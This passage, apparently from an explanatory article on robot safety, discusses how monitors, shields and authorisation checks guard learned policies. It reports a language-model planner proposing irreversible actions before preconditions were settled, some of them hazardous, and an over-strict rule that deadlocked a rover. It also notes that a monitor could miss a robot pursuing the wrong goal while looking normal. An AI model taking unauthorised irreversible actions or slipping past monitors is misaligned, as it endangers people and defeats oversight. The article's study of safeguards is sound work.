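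Too much caution can cause rear-end collisions, block ambulances, and even keep a robot from getting the information it lacks. Under the stricter lunar rule, 328 trials ended because the planner had used up its permitted calls, and in 319 of them the rover had not determined what, if anything, it was holding. It needed an empty gripper to read a serial plate, but it could empty the gripper only by putting the object on a support confirmed to be free, and confirming that required reading the plate. Huang and colleagues' own rule avoids this deadlock by letting the rover try a support that may be occupied.

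### When the learned rule is wrong

Some of these safeguards don't help a robot that sees correctly but has learned the wrong rule. If a network has learned to brake only when the dashboard light is on, comparing cameras will confirm that the light is off, and image repair will at best make the light easier to see.

Monitors can help because some respond to the robot's behaviour as well as its input. *OGAM* tested one such monitor by changing the wording of the instruction while keeping the scene the same. All four policies had completed every task with the original wording, but with new wording, OpenVLA succeeded in 48% of attempts and π0.5 in 92%. The monitor caught most of the resulting failures, even though no sensor was at fault. It compares each run with successful ones, so it may miss a robot that pursues the wrong goal while appearing to behave normally.

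Shields and authorisation checks offer the most protection against acting on false information, provided that people write their rules separately from the learned policy. In 58 detailed runs under Huang and colleagues' rule, the language model, while working normally, proposed an irreversible action 19 times when a precondition was still unsettled. The researchers inserted four more such proposals, and the program held back all 23. Under the looser rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, eight of which were hazardous.

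A shield blocks only what its rules forbid, so it won't correct a robot that safely puts the cup on the wrong side of the table. It also needs its own perception. A rule against hitting people could halt the warehouse robot that learned to stop only for yellow vests, unless the shield's person detector was trained on the same recordings.
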